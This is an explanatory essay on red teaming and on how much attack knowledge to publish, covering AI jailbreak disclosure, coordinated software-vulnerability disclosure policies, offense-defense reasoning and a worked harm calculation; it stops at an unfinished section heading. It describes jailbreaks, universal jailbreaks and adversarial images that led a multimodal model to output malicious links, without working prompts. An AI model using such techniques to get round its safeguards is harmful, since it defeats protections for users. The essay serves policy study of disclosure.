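# Red Teaming and the Disclosure of Attack Knowledge: From Software Flaws and Jailbreaks to Taxonomies of Manipulation

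## Red teaming, attack knowledge and the question of what to publish

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find failures before real adversaries do. Armies have used it on war plans, and security firms have used it on computer networks. Since about 2022, AI companies and academics have also used it on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Red teaming is a form of adversarial testing, which covers any probing of a system with inputs chosen, by a person or a machine, to make it fail.

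A successful test produces attack knowledge, which is any information that helps someone make a system or a person fail. It may be only the fact that a weakness exists, or it may be a working tool. Such knowledge is dual use, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm. Whoever holds it has to decide how much to publish and whether to tell anyone before publishing.

### From war games to language models

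The term "red team" comes from military exercises. In Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army played in the early nineteenth century, blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, ran simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The Pentagon later broadened the term. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report to the US Secretary of Defense, counts stand-ins for an enemy, devil's advocates and independent advisers as red teams because they all challenge the plans of the organisation that set them up.

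That Defense Science Board report already shows both a risk of disclosing a red team's findings and a benefit of sharing them. It lists leaking findings to outsiders among the typical causes of failure, because a team that does so loses the confidence of decision makers. It also describes a Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for weaknesses the Soviet Union might exploit to threaten American missile submarines. The Navy's own anti-submarine forces were a "shadow" customer, since ideas for finding American submarines could also help them find other submarines.

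Computing adopted the practice when time-sharing machines, which many people used at once over communication lines, gave outsiders a way in. In the 1970s the US government and its contractors organised "tiger teams" to break into such machines, and the teams nearly always succeeded. This was early penetration testing, in which a system's owner authorises an attack to learn where the defences fail. Hunt (2012), in *US Government Computer Penetration Programs and the Implications for Cyberwar*, traces how security analysts became expert in penetration by examining the country's own time-sharing systems, and how US intelligence agencies eventually used penetration techniques in offensive cyberattacks.

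Disputes over what to publish are as old as the field. One of its founding documents, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), opens by stating that it contains "no information not available in a well stocked technical library" or unknown to computer experts. It was nevertheless marked CONFIDENTIAL, which the Board called "a prudent step to control dissemination" because readers would take the text for an authoritative Pentagon product and a hint of policies to come. The government restricted it for nine years, until RAND reissued it, cleared for public release, in October 1979.

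Machine-learning researchers came to study attacks differently, through adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misreads them. An altered photograph of a bus still looks like a bus, for example, but the image classifier no longer labels it as one. Papers on the effect multiplied from about 2013. Most came from researchers interested in how models fail, not from teams that an organisation had hired to attack it, and the researchers published their methods openly, as they would any other result. This research now covers chatbots too. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which imperceptible changes to an image led a model that accepts pictures to reply with misinformation or a malicious link.

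Red teaming of language models took its present shape in 2022. DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for another, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke its models and released 38,961 of their attacks. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared that November, few people in AI without a military or cybersecurity background knew the term. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. In October 2023, a US executive order, since revoked, brought the practice into federal policy and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

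### How loosely people use the term

That definition leaves open what counts as a flaw, who should look for it, and what should happen to the findings. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises (on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, plus the DEF CON event) and 104 research papers, and found no agreed definition of red teaming. The term covered both crowdworkers who spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task and specialists who tested a model for six or seven months before its release. Even so, 98% of respondents in a survey cited by the review agreed that laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. All six exercises turned up problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision against release.

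There was also no standard for what testers disclosed. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in three of the six cases, and released the full set of attacks in only one of those three. Feffer and colleagues suggest that evaluators kept quiet partly for fear of inspiring attackers. They accept this concern but argue that silence does harm, because outsiders cannot tell which risks a team examined and which it knowingly left alone. A list of untested areas would help an attacker somewhat, but far less than a list of successful attacks. Cost figures would hardly help at all, yet none of the six cases reported them in full. Six publicly reported cases are a small sample, and the review does not cover what companies do without reporting it.

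The meaning of "red teaming" was still largely unsettled when CSET (2025), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, summarised a workshop it had held in December 2024. Participants acknowledged that no best practices existed and generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, though some researchers disputed even that. People also used the term for capability elicitation, which means testing what a system can do, whether or not anyone is attacking it. CSET cautions that red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none.

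Several writers want to tie AI red teaming more closely to cybersecurity. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) presents it as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming that could gain much from the older field's tools and habits. Majumdar and colleagues want AI testers to draw on that field's experience in both testing and reporting, but they complain that today's teams test models in isolation and neglect the products and institutions around them. Much of the work is now automated. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 manual. Some of the teams behind them publish their full instructions to testers, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and some report red teaming without describing the instructions.

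### The vocabulary of attack and disclosure

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards should block. A *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of harmful requests. Both exploit a *flaw*, which AI researchers define as conditions or behaviour that let an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. The term is broader than "security vulnerability" in software engineering. For example, a chatbot that encourages a distressed user to stop eating has a flaw even if nobody has breached its security.

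Someone who finds a flaw can choose *full disclosure*, publishing the details to everyone as early as possible. The alternative with the longest institutional history in software is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. The *embargo* is the period before publication, when the flaw is kept from the public. Since reporting a flaw usually means admitting to an attack on somebody's product, researchers also ask for *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue, ban or otherwise punish people who test in good faith.

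An *artefact* is a reusable product of attack research, such as code, a prompt set, a transcript or a dataset. Its makers can post it for anyone to download, or offer *gated access*, releasing it only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Makers who gate access are trying to limit *uplift*, which is what an attacker can do with a piece of knowledge beyond what they could do without it. Uplift depends on the reader as well as the text, since a script that an expert could write in an afternoon may be a novice's only means of attack. CSET points out that the uplift a hacker gets from a language model varies with the hacker's existing expertise, how they use the model and the network they are attacking.

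### A ladder of detail

Someone who discovers an attack has several options between silence and full publication. Suppose a locksmith discovers that a common front-door lock can be opened without its key. She can tell the public any of the following.

| Rung | What she discloses | The faulty lock | The equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A weakness exists | This make of lock opens without its key | The model's safeguards fail on some requests |
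| 2 | Its general class | The fault lies in a spring, not in the key or the frame | The failures occur in long conversations |
| 3 | The method | How to shift the spring, step by step | The procedure for producing prompts that succeed |
| 4 | A working artefact | A finished tool that opens every lock of this make | Code or a set of prompts, ready to run |
| 5 | The harmful output obtained | The private papers that lay behind the door | The text that the model should have refused to write |

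Each step from the first rung to the fourth saves the reader work, but how much depends on the reader's skill. A practised burglar who hears about the spring may work out the method by evening, while most people would need the finished tool. So a finder who discloses only the general class stops unskilled attackers more reliably than skilled ones.

Unlike the rest, the harmful output doesn't explain how the attack works. It shows that the attack succeeded and how bad the consequences could be. But some outputs remain dangerous after the developer fixes the flaw that produced them. A detailed recipe for a poison, for example, would still help a poisoner. Researchers can therefore decide separately what to do with the method and the output, either publishing the method and redacting the output or showing part of the output and withholding the method.

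### Why defenders and attackers need the same details

An AI developer who is told only that a model can be jailbroken cannot fix it. The developer has to see the attack work, find the cause, change the model and then try the same attack again. Other people also have reasons to repeat the attack, such as a rival firm whose model may share the weakness, an academic who doubts the claim, or a customer checking whether the fix worked. Each of them needs something close to the method, and would work faster with the artefact, but anyone else who reads the same instructions can use them too.

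The success rate of attacks on language models can depend on the instructions the attacker receives. In their 2026 experiments, Feffer and colleagues launched 22,500 attacks on five target models, keeping the attacking model and its procedure fixed and varying only its instructions. When the instructions included worked examples, 21.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.4% when they did not. The examples were part of five templates borrowed from real exercises, so other features of those templates may account for some of the gap. The team still reasonably concludes that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without knowing what the testers were told to do. Where printing the exact wording would be risky, they propose describing the instructions along thirteen dimensions, such as length, expertise required and the presence of examples. This would let readers compare two exercises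 without giving them enough detail to repeat either one.

Feffer and colleagues disclose some parts of their work more fully than others. They name their attack method, but cut short a sample output about making a toxin before the operative steps. They withhold the raw collection of attacks and responses from the public, offer it on request to researchers and to safety teams at the affected developers, and promise to notify the developers of the five target models before any release. They argue that the paper provides little uplift because the method and the original templates were public before they began, so it adds mainly a general finding about how to write instructions. For reproducibility, they also list the raw collection among their supplementary materials, subject to those conditions. The restriction is sensible, but it means that most readers have to take the underlying data on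 trust.

Besides security, CSET mentions proprietary data as an understandable reason for companies not to publish test details. When a company withholds them, outsiders have no good way of telling which reason it had.

### When the system under attack is a person

Red teams have long attacked people as well as machines. Majumdar and colleagues count social engineering, which includes tricks such as phishing emails and impersonation, among the standard parts of a cybersecurity exercise. More broadly, a *manipulation taxonomy* is an organised list of ways to influence a person's beliefs or choices by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, such as false urgency or feigned friendship. An auditor can use the list to check whether a chatbot manipulates its users. A teacher can use it for *inoculation*, which is training people to recognise a manipulation technique so that it works less well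 on them, but a fraudster can also use it to choose which techniques to try on victims.

People who publish a taxonomy of manipulation techniques need an answer to the charge that they are writing a manual, and they can borrow one from red-teaming research. Researchers in that field describe attacks publicly and regard this as a service to defenders. The same reasoning applies to manipulation, because manipulators already know the techniques, while nobody can measure a technique, train a model to avoid it or warn the public about it until someone has described it. A taxonomy even seems easier to defend than some attack papers, since it usually gives only the general class of a technique or a sketch of the method, while some attack papers include working code. Much of what it lists may also be as familiar as the contents of the Pentagon's 1970 computer-security report, although organising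 familiar techniques itself helps anyone who wants to use them.

The precedent fits less well for repair. A locksmith who finds a faulty lock can keep quiet while its maker redesigns it. When a person gives in to false urgency, there is no vendor to notify and no one can issue a patch, so an embargo on the taxonomy would have no natural end.

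## How software security learned to coordinate disclosure

AI researchers borrowed coordinated disclosure from software security, where it came out of a long quarrel over whether vendors deserved any secrecy at all.

### From private report to public advisory

A coordinated disclosure typically goes through eight steps.

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers who maintain the software. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software, a report typically describes the likely harm, the affected versions and, where possible, the steps that reproduce the flaw.
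2. The vendor acknowledges the report. Some never do, so finders plan for silence. Under the 2027 terms of Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to take an unanswered report to an outside coordinator after 15 days.
3. The vendor's engineers reproduce the flaw, to check that it is real and that they understand its cause.
4. They write and test a fix, usually a patch, which is an update that replaces the faulty code.
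5. The embargo runs in the meantime. It may extend to other firms that ship the same code and need time to prepare their own patches.
6. The vendor releases the patch with an advisory, a public notice that tells users which versions are at risk and what to install.
7. The advisory carries an identifier from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that the non-profit MITRE launched in 1999. An identifier such as CVE-2026-4747 consists of a year and a serial number. It lets an administrator, a journalist and the maker of a scanning tool know that they are discussing the same flaw.
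8. The vendor credits the finder. Credit is often the only reward, though some vendors also pay a bug bounty, sometimes on condition that the finder keeps quiet.

Google Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, reported a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026 and set a deadline of 28 January 2027, 90 days later, according to its *Reporting Transparency*. Its *90+30 policy*, in force on the day of the report, tied publication to the date of the patch. If Apple released a patch on day 47 (16 December), Project Zero would publish the details 30 days later, on 15 January. A patch on day 83 (21 January) would move publication to 20 February. If Apple had no patch ready by 28 January, Project Zero would publish that day, unless Apple asked for a grace period and could finish within another 14 days.

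Some embargoes have lasted much longer. The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in the design of computer processors, lasted about seven months, until researchers published them in January 2018.

### The quarrel over secrecy

Locksmiths argued in the nineteenth century about whether to keep the weaknesses of locks within the trade. In computing, the argument took shape around CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The US Defense Department's research agency set it up in 1988, just after a self-copying program known as the Morris worm disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. CERT/CC received reports of flaws privately, passed them to vendors and warned the public when a fix was available.

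Many finders thought this favored the vendors too much. On 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list whose policy was to publish flaws whether or not the vendor had responded. It had 2,500 subscribers by May 1995 and more than 40,000 by February 2000. Elias Levy, who moderated it for five years, later recalled that "vendors weren't making any patches" at the time, so subscribers worked out how to fix the software themselves. Posts stopped in early 2021, and a new owner revived the list in August 2026.

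Vendors objected that publishing the details of a flaw before a patch existed helped unskilled attackers far more than ordinary users. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, made this case in a 2001 essay that called full disclosure "information anarchy". Supporters of full disclosure replied that several people often find the same flaw independently, so keeping it secret leaves users exposed to whoever found it first. They added that administrators who know about a flaw can protect the affected system or switch it off, and that customers cannot press for a fix to a flaw they have never heard of. In 2007 the security writer Bruce Schneier called full disclosure "a damned good idea" and argued that public scrutiny was the only reliable way to improve security.

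The two sides disagreed about what vendors would do if nobody pushed them. Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise that gives the vendor a head start but does not let it extend that head start indefinitely. CERT/CC adopted a 45-day default in 2000. Project Zero, which Google founded in 2014, made 90 days the best-known limit, while the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allows 120. Culp's essay had led to the name "responsible disclosure", which made anyone who published early sound irresponsible, and Microsoft itself later asked people to say "coordinated" instead.

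Project Zero has kept adjusting its disclosure rule. In 2020 it tried giving vendors 90 days both to write a patch and to get users to install it, hoping that they would ship patches early. The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period* quotes the team's Tim Willis as saying that it saw no significant shift in how quickly vendors developed patches. In 2021 the team added a separate 30 days for installation. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial of the least detailed form of disclosure, in which Project Zero would name the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report.

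### What publication does to vendors and attackers

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, turned the dispute over disclosure into two questions that data could address: whether disclosure makes attackers more likely to exploit a flaw, and whether it makes vendors more likely to release a patch.

The clearest figures concern vendors and come from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, in which Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source vendors moved faster than closed-source ones.

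Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. They tentatively attributed this to the centre's closer contact with vendors and the quality of its analysis. Publicity and coordination through a trusted intermediary both seem to have sped up vendors' responses.

These data are observational, since nobody assigned flaws at random to publication or secrecy. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, used data released by Arora and his co-authors to plot how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 had stayed unpatched, and read the curve as evidence against the popular belief that publicity speeds up repair. A raw curve can mislead if the flaws that became public early were also the hardest to fix. A statistical model can correct for such differences only if its makers measured them. The data also predate routine automatic updates, so the 29-day figure is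 weak evidence about how vendors behave now.

Publishing a working attack may affect vendors differently from publishing a description. Kenna Security, a vulnerability-management company, and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. According to their press release, which TMCnet (2020) carried, releasing exploit code before a patch was available created no sense of urgency among companies to fix the problem. Kenna had a product to sell, but the finding counts against the idea that more detail always puts more pressure on the vendor.

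The effect on attackers is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened if the details had stayed secret. Individual cases show only that attackers use what researchers publish. In late April 2026 a team called Xint Code published a flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, and within days Iranian attackers were using it to hijack machines, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Some of those attackers might have found the flaw anyway, and some administrators presumably protected their servers because they read about it, so a count of attacks after publication cannot separate these effects.

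### What coordinated disclosure takes for granted

The eight steps make sense only if four conditions hold. There must be an identifiable vendor to receive the report. The flaw must be discrete, so that finder and vendor can agree on what it is and when it is gone. Somebody must be able to ship a fix, and users must install it. Most ordinary software bugs meet these conditions well enough, but finders have had to write exceptions for the ones that don't.

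The vendor may be one volunteer who has lost interest, so OpenAI reserves the right to publish when a maintainer is unreachable or unlikely to act. Dozens of vendors may also have copied the same faulty code. When a flaw follows a pattern across many projects, Anthropic aims to inform every affected maintainer before the finding becomes public.

People can disagree about whether even a discrete bug has been fixed. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero often exchanged several messages with a vendor before the two agreed. She expects the question to get harder as vendors experiment with remedies other than patches, such as temporarily disabling the part of a program that contains the flaw.

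Hardware flaws are harder to patch than software flaws, because a chip maker cannot send new circuits over the internet. Project Zero made exceptions to its deadline for Spectre and Meltdown. Anthropic likewise plans to agree on separate timetables for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

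The delay before users install a patch, known as the patch gap, is a problem because the patch reveals the flaw. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what the vendor changed and work backwards to the weakness. Project Zero's extra 30 days therefore protected users only as long as finding the flaw this way was slow.

### When AI systems find the flaws

By 2026, language models had made turning published patches into exploits fast. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, used a language model to develop a working exploit in 30 minutes from the patches for React, a widely used tool for building websites. The Decoder notes that experienced engineers used to need days for such work.

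Anand also found that embargoed flaws no longer stay known to only one finder. When he reported a hole in an online shop that let customers check out without paying, the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He asked how many others had found it and kept quiet, if ten honest people had already reported it. A week after the Linux flaw in April, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim and the makers of Linux distributions agreed to a five-day embargo on another flaw. Others who had independently found the same class of flaw published within hours, before any distribution had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

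Project Zero responded in November 2026 with its "Full 90" rule. The team will now publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has a fix. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now derive a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding details for a month after the patch only gives users a false sense of secrecy. Her team also finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one.

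Under Full 90, a case like the Apple one would become public on 28 January whatever Apple did. A patch on 16 December would leave users 43 days to install it, but a patch on 21 January would leave them only seven. This rewards early patching. The 2020 trial was meant to do much the same, but it barely changed how quickly vendors worked. Project Zero hopes the planned cuts to 60 and 30 days will get them to patch faster.

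The three organisations have settled on different terms for the flaws they find in other people's software.

| Finder | When details become public | If attackers are already using the flaw | Effect of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days after the report, fixed or not; 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 | Google's separate rules for exploited flaws apply | None |
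| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | After 30 or 45 days, or when a patch appears if that is sooner; full technical details usually 30 days after the patch | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | 30 days for critical and high, 45 for the rest |
| OpenAI, policy of September 2025 | No fixed deadline; usually when the vendor consents | OpenAI may publish without consent | None stated |

Whether severity should affect a disclosure deadline depends on what the deadline is for. Silvanovich argues, correctly, that a flaw's severity affects how much damage it can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. But this doesn't settle the question, because severity increases the harm from secrecy if attackers already know about the flaw, and the harm from publication if they don't and no patch exists. The better argument for Anthropic's two deadlines is that maintainers have limited time and should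 spend it on the worst bugs. Vendors made a similar argument to Project Zero, warning that a harsh deadline could push its reports ahead of more serious ones from other people. They also feared that publishing unfixed flaws would reveal them to attackers, and that vendors who couldn't meet the deadline would stop trying.

A deadline also loses force if the finder doesn't keep it. In June 2026 VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, pointed out that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed their 90-day deadline without publication. It also complained that the policy contradicted itself. Even in the current text, Anthropic promises both to share details as soon as a patch appears and to wait 30 days after it. These promises are compatible only if the details it shares first fall short of the full technical account. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in November Anthropic gave maintainers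 another 30 days on serious bugs that were already overdue. The extension was considerate, but it also showed maintainers that the deadline could move.

OpenAI's terms are closest to the vendors' side of the old dispute over disclosure. It keeps reports private by default and does not commit to a publication date, but it may publish without consent if, for example, a vendor has not acted with "appropriate diligence". Vendors therefore have no date to plan around and much less reason to hurry.

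Shorter patch deadlines won't give maintainers more time to fix flaws. VulnCheck counted 100,000 new flaws in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. In the same article, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". Part of their workload is duplicate reports, because many people now run the same tools on the same code and find the same bug. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, observe that coordinated disclosure developed around the speed at which humans work. They want finders to send a proposed patch and a test with each report, and maintainers to have their own AI tools for sorting out duplicates.

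Anthropic's models have found possible flaws in open-source software faster than people have checked and patched them. By 2 November 2026 the models had flagged 37,966. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, 3,225 of them directly and without that outside check. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports and, as far as the company knew, patched 629 flaws, or about 12% of those reported. That share will probably rise, since many reports were recent and patches take time.

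But a disclosure deadline starts only when the finder sends the report. Anthropic admits that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they lack the capacity to report, and it tries to send maintainers no more reports than they can handle. For each unreported finding, it publishes only a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but will let the company prove later that it had recorded it. Anthropic justifies its 30-day limit by arguing that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. That reasoning also applies to the bugs still in its queue, which maintainers don't yet know about.

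## When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Anthropic's case for short deadlines depends on a guess that attackers will soon find the same bugs on their own. A finder deciding whether to publish must also guess what defenders will do with the details.

In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire sorted cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of his article, he did this to explain why computer-security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Openness suits software that many strangers use and can help repair. An army is better served by secrecy because it knows who its defenders are and can order them to change their defences.

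### The factors on each side

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a longer list of factors for AI research. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model. OpenAI held back the larger versions in February 2019 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and its critics also drew their arguments from that field.

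Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have learned its contents anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this *counterfactual possession*. It depends on whether attackers could make the discovery themselves and how freely they share what they find with each other. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the possibility that another research group will publish the same finding. An author who expects a rival to publish next month may be right that her own paper changes little, but if everyone reasons this way, the whole field publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe would have her ask which decision she wants the whole field to make.

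To benefit from published research, attackers must come across it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others supply only one part of an expensive project. Even defensive research can help attackers, since the design of a detection system may show them how to evade it.

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". How wide it is depends on what researchers release. If only a handful of scientists could have made the discovery, the zone includes very capable attackers. Releasing ready-made exploit code extends it to "script kiddies", who run attacks they could not write themselves.

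Like attackers, defenders may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. A warning helps them most when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows about the one being disclosed, and helps little when the possible misuse is obvious. The benefit also depends on how many people look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to distribute. For example, a website's owner can fix its code for every visitor at once, but fixing a flawed door lock means replacing it on every door.

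### Why conclusions from software may not carry over

Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many machines install it automatically. Bugs are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers are more likely to know about them before publication.

Publication helps defenders less in other fields. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but does not help its neighbour defend against one.

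Shevlane and Dafoe give three reasons why much AI research is less like research on software flaws than its authors assume. The main one is that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by voice. That habit is useful, and nobody can patch it. Researchers can warn the public about fakes, but the public may then distrust genuine recordings too. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and research groups, adds that researchers who learn how to make realistic fake video have no obvious vendor to notify, because the weakness lies in human vision.

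Detection only partly substitutes for a fix. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, reports that once the articles caught by its detector were removed, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector was retrained on many of them. A telephone company that wanted to catch synthetic voices might have to monitor calls, and would sometimes flag real people.

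The third reason is that the defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers, so they may well have made the discovery anyway. Some hostile states could have done so too, but Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers, because most attackers have less talent and computing power.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The paper considers only security, leaving out the economic and scientific benefits of openness, which could still justify publication.

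Their argument is strongest for research that gives people a new means of deceiving others. A jailbreak is different because it attacks a product that a developer maintains. The developer of a hosted chatbot can change its safeguards for every user at once, as a website's owner can, but may not have a fix that stops the attack completely.

### An inequality for the decision

A few of these factors are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose that every would-be attacker who has a usable method attacks once, and let

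- *p* be the share of would-be attackers who have a usable method if the finder keeps quiet;
- *q* be the share who have one after publication;
- *e* be the share of attacks that the fix stops on a system that has it;
- *u*₀ and *u*₁ be the shares of affected systems that have the fix without publication and with it.

Publication lowers the expected harm when

*q* × (1 − *e* × *u*₁) < *p* × (1 − *e* × *u*₀).

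The left side is the harm after publication, and the right side is the harm if the finder keeps quiet. The number of would-be attackers and the damage from each successful attack would multiply both sides equally, so they cancel out. As Shevlane and Dafoe also observe, a more dangerous flaw makes the decision more important but does not change which choice is better.

All the numbers below are invented. The two cases differ only in how well the fix works.

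| | Patchable software bug | Jailbreak that can be only partly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have a usable method without publication (*p*) | 20% | 20% |
| Have one after publication (*q*) | 60% | 60% |
| **Attacks that the fix stops (*e*)** | **100%** | **40%** |
| Systems with the fix without publication (*u*₀) | 50% | 50% |
| Systems with the fix after publication (*u*₁) | 95% | 95% |
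| Successful attacks if the finder keeps quiet | 200 × 0.50 = 100 | 200 × 0.80 = 160 |
| Successful attacks after publication | 600 × 0.05 = 30 | 600 × 0.62 = 372 |

Publication triples the number of equipped attackers in both cases. For the software bug this hardly matters, because 95% of systems are now immune. For the jailbreak, publication more than doubles the number of successful attacks. If nothing else changed, the fix would have to stop about 85% of attacks for publication to do more good than harm.

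Other inputs can also change whether publication reduces or increases harm. If 465 or more of the 1,000 attackers would have had the jailbreak anyway, publishing it would no longer increase the harm. And if publication brought the software patch to fewer than 83% of systems, not publishing would have been safer.

A finder can also report privately and never publish the method. If private reports brought the jailbreak fix to the same 95% of systems without equipping any new attackers, there would be 124 successful attacks, fewer than under either option in the table. But the finder may not know every developer whose model shares the weakness, and some developers may ignore the report.

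The weakest assumption is that all attackers do equal damage. The 400 attackers whom publication equips could not find the jailbreak alone, so they may also be less dangerous. If each did only a tenth of the usual damage, publication would result in the equivalent of 149 attacks, slightly fewer than the 160 expected if the finder stayed silent. A finder who counts attackers without considering how much damage each would do can therefore overstate the harm of publishing.

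### "Attackers already know"

In terms of the inequality, to make this argument is to claim that *p* is close to *q*. Good evidence would be attacks in the wild, or signs that attackers often independently find what researchers find.

Older estimates of how often software flaws are rediscovered disagree. CyberScoop reported RAND's 2017 estimate that outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws after a year and only 40% after 14 years. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android phones. A critic of RAND's study told The Intercept (2017) that people who hunt bugs for rewards look for different flaws than attackers do. If so, a bug that two honest researchers report may still be unknown to attackers, who may share other bugs that no honest researcher has seen.

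These rates are probably too low now that people use language models to find flaws, but the new evidence is anecdotal. In oss-security's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a mailing-list thread, one contributor proposed treating any flaw found with a language model as already public. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, supported him, saying that independent groups were reporting the same flaws during embargoes. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs reported to his project are reported more than once. A seller of AI security tools disagreed, saying that he had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate.

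Even a high rate of rediscovery shows only that somebody else has found the flaw. The argument depends on a large share of would-be attackers having it in a usable form. Bagnall added that language models make it easier to build an exploit from an announcement, and saw this as a reason to coordinate fixes. Publication may then equip many people who would not have looked for the flaw.

The same gap appeared in the dispute over GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. They showed that people outside OpenAI could rebuild it from what the company had published. But as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, many people who can rebuild a system from a paper could not have come up with the paper's ideas themselves.

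### "Security through obscurity fails"

The slogan comes from a narrower rule in cryptography, Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, so long as the key is secret. *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire from Princeton's technology-policy centre (CITP), explains why a key is a better secret than the cipher's design. The key's owner can use different keys in different places, so that losing one does limited damage, and can calculate how hard a random key is to guess.

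Secrecy about a system's design works badly when attackers can probe it easily and often. Swire's examples are firewalls, encryption and mass-market software. A public chatbot is similar because anyone can try thousands of prompts and see which succeed. Researchers can test whether secrecy helps by measuring how quickly outsiders work out a secret safeguard or attack, since secrecy achieves almost nothing if they need only a day.

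Kerckhoffs' principle, that designers should not depend on secrecy when a better defence is available, applies less well to publishing jailbreaks. It does not imply that a researcher who finds a weakness with no complete fix should give everybody the method. Withholding the method may only delay attackers, but the delay is useful if developers use it to improve their safeguards. Partnership on AI similarly expects partial and staged releases to inconvenience malicious users and gain time, but not to stop misuse permanently.

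### "Publication forces a fix"

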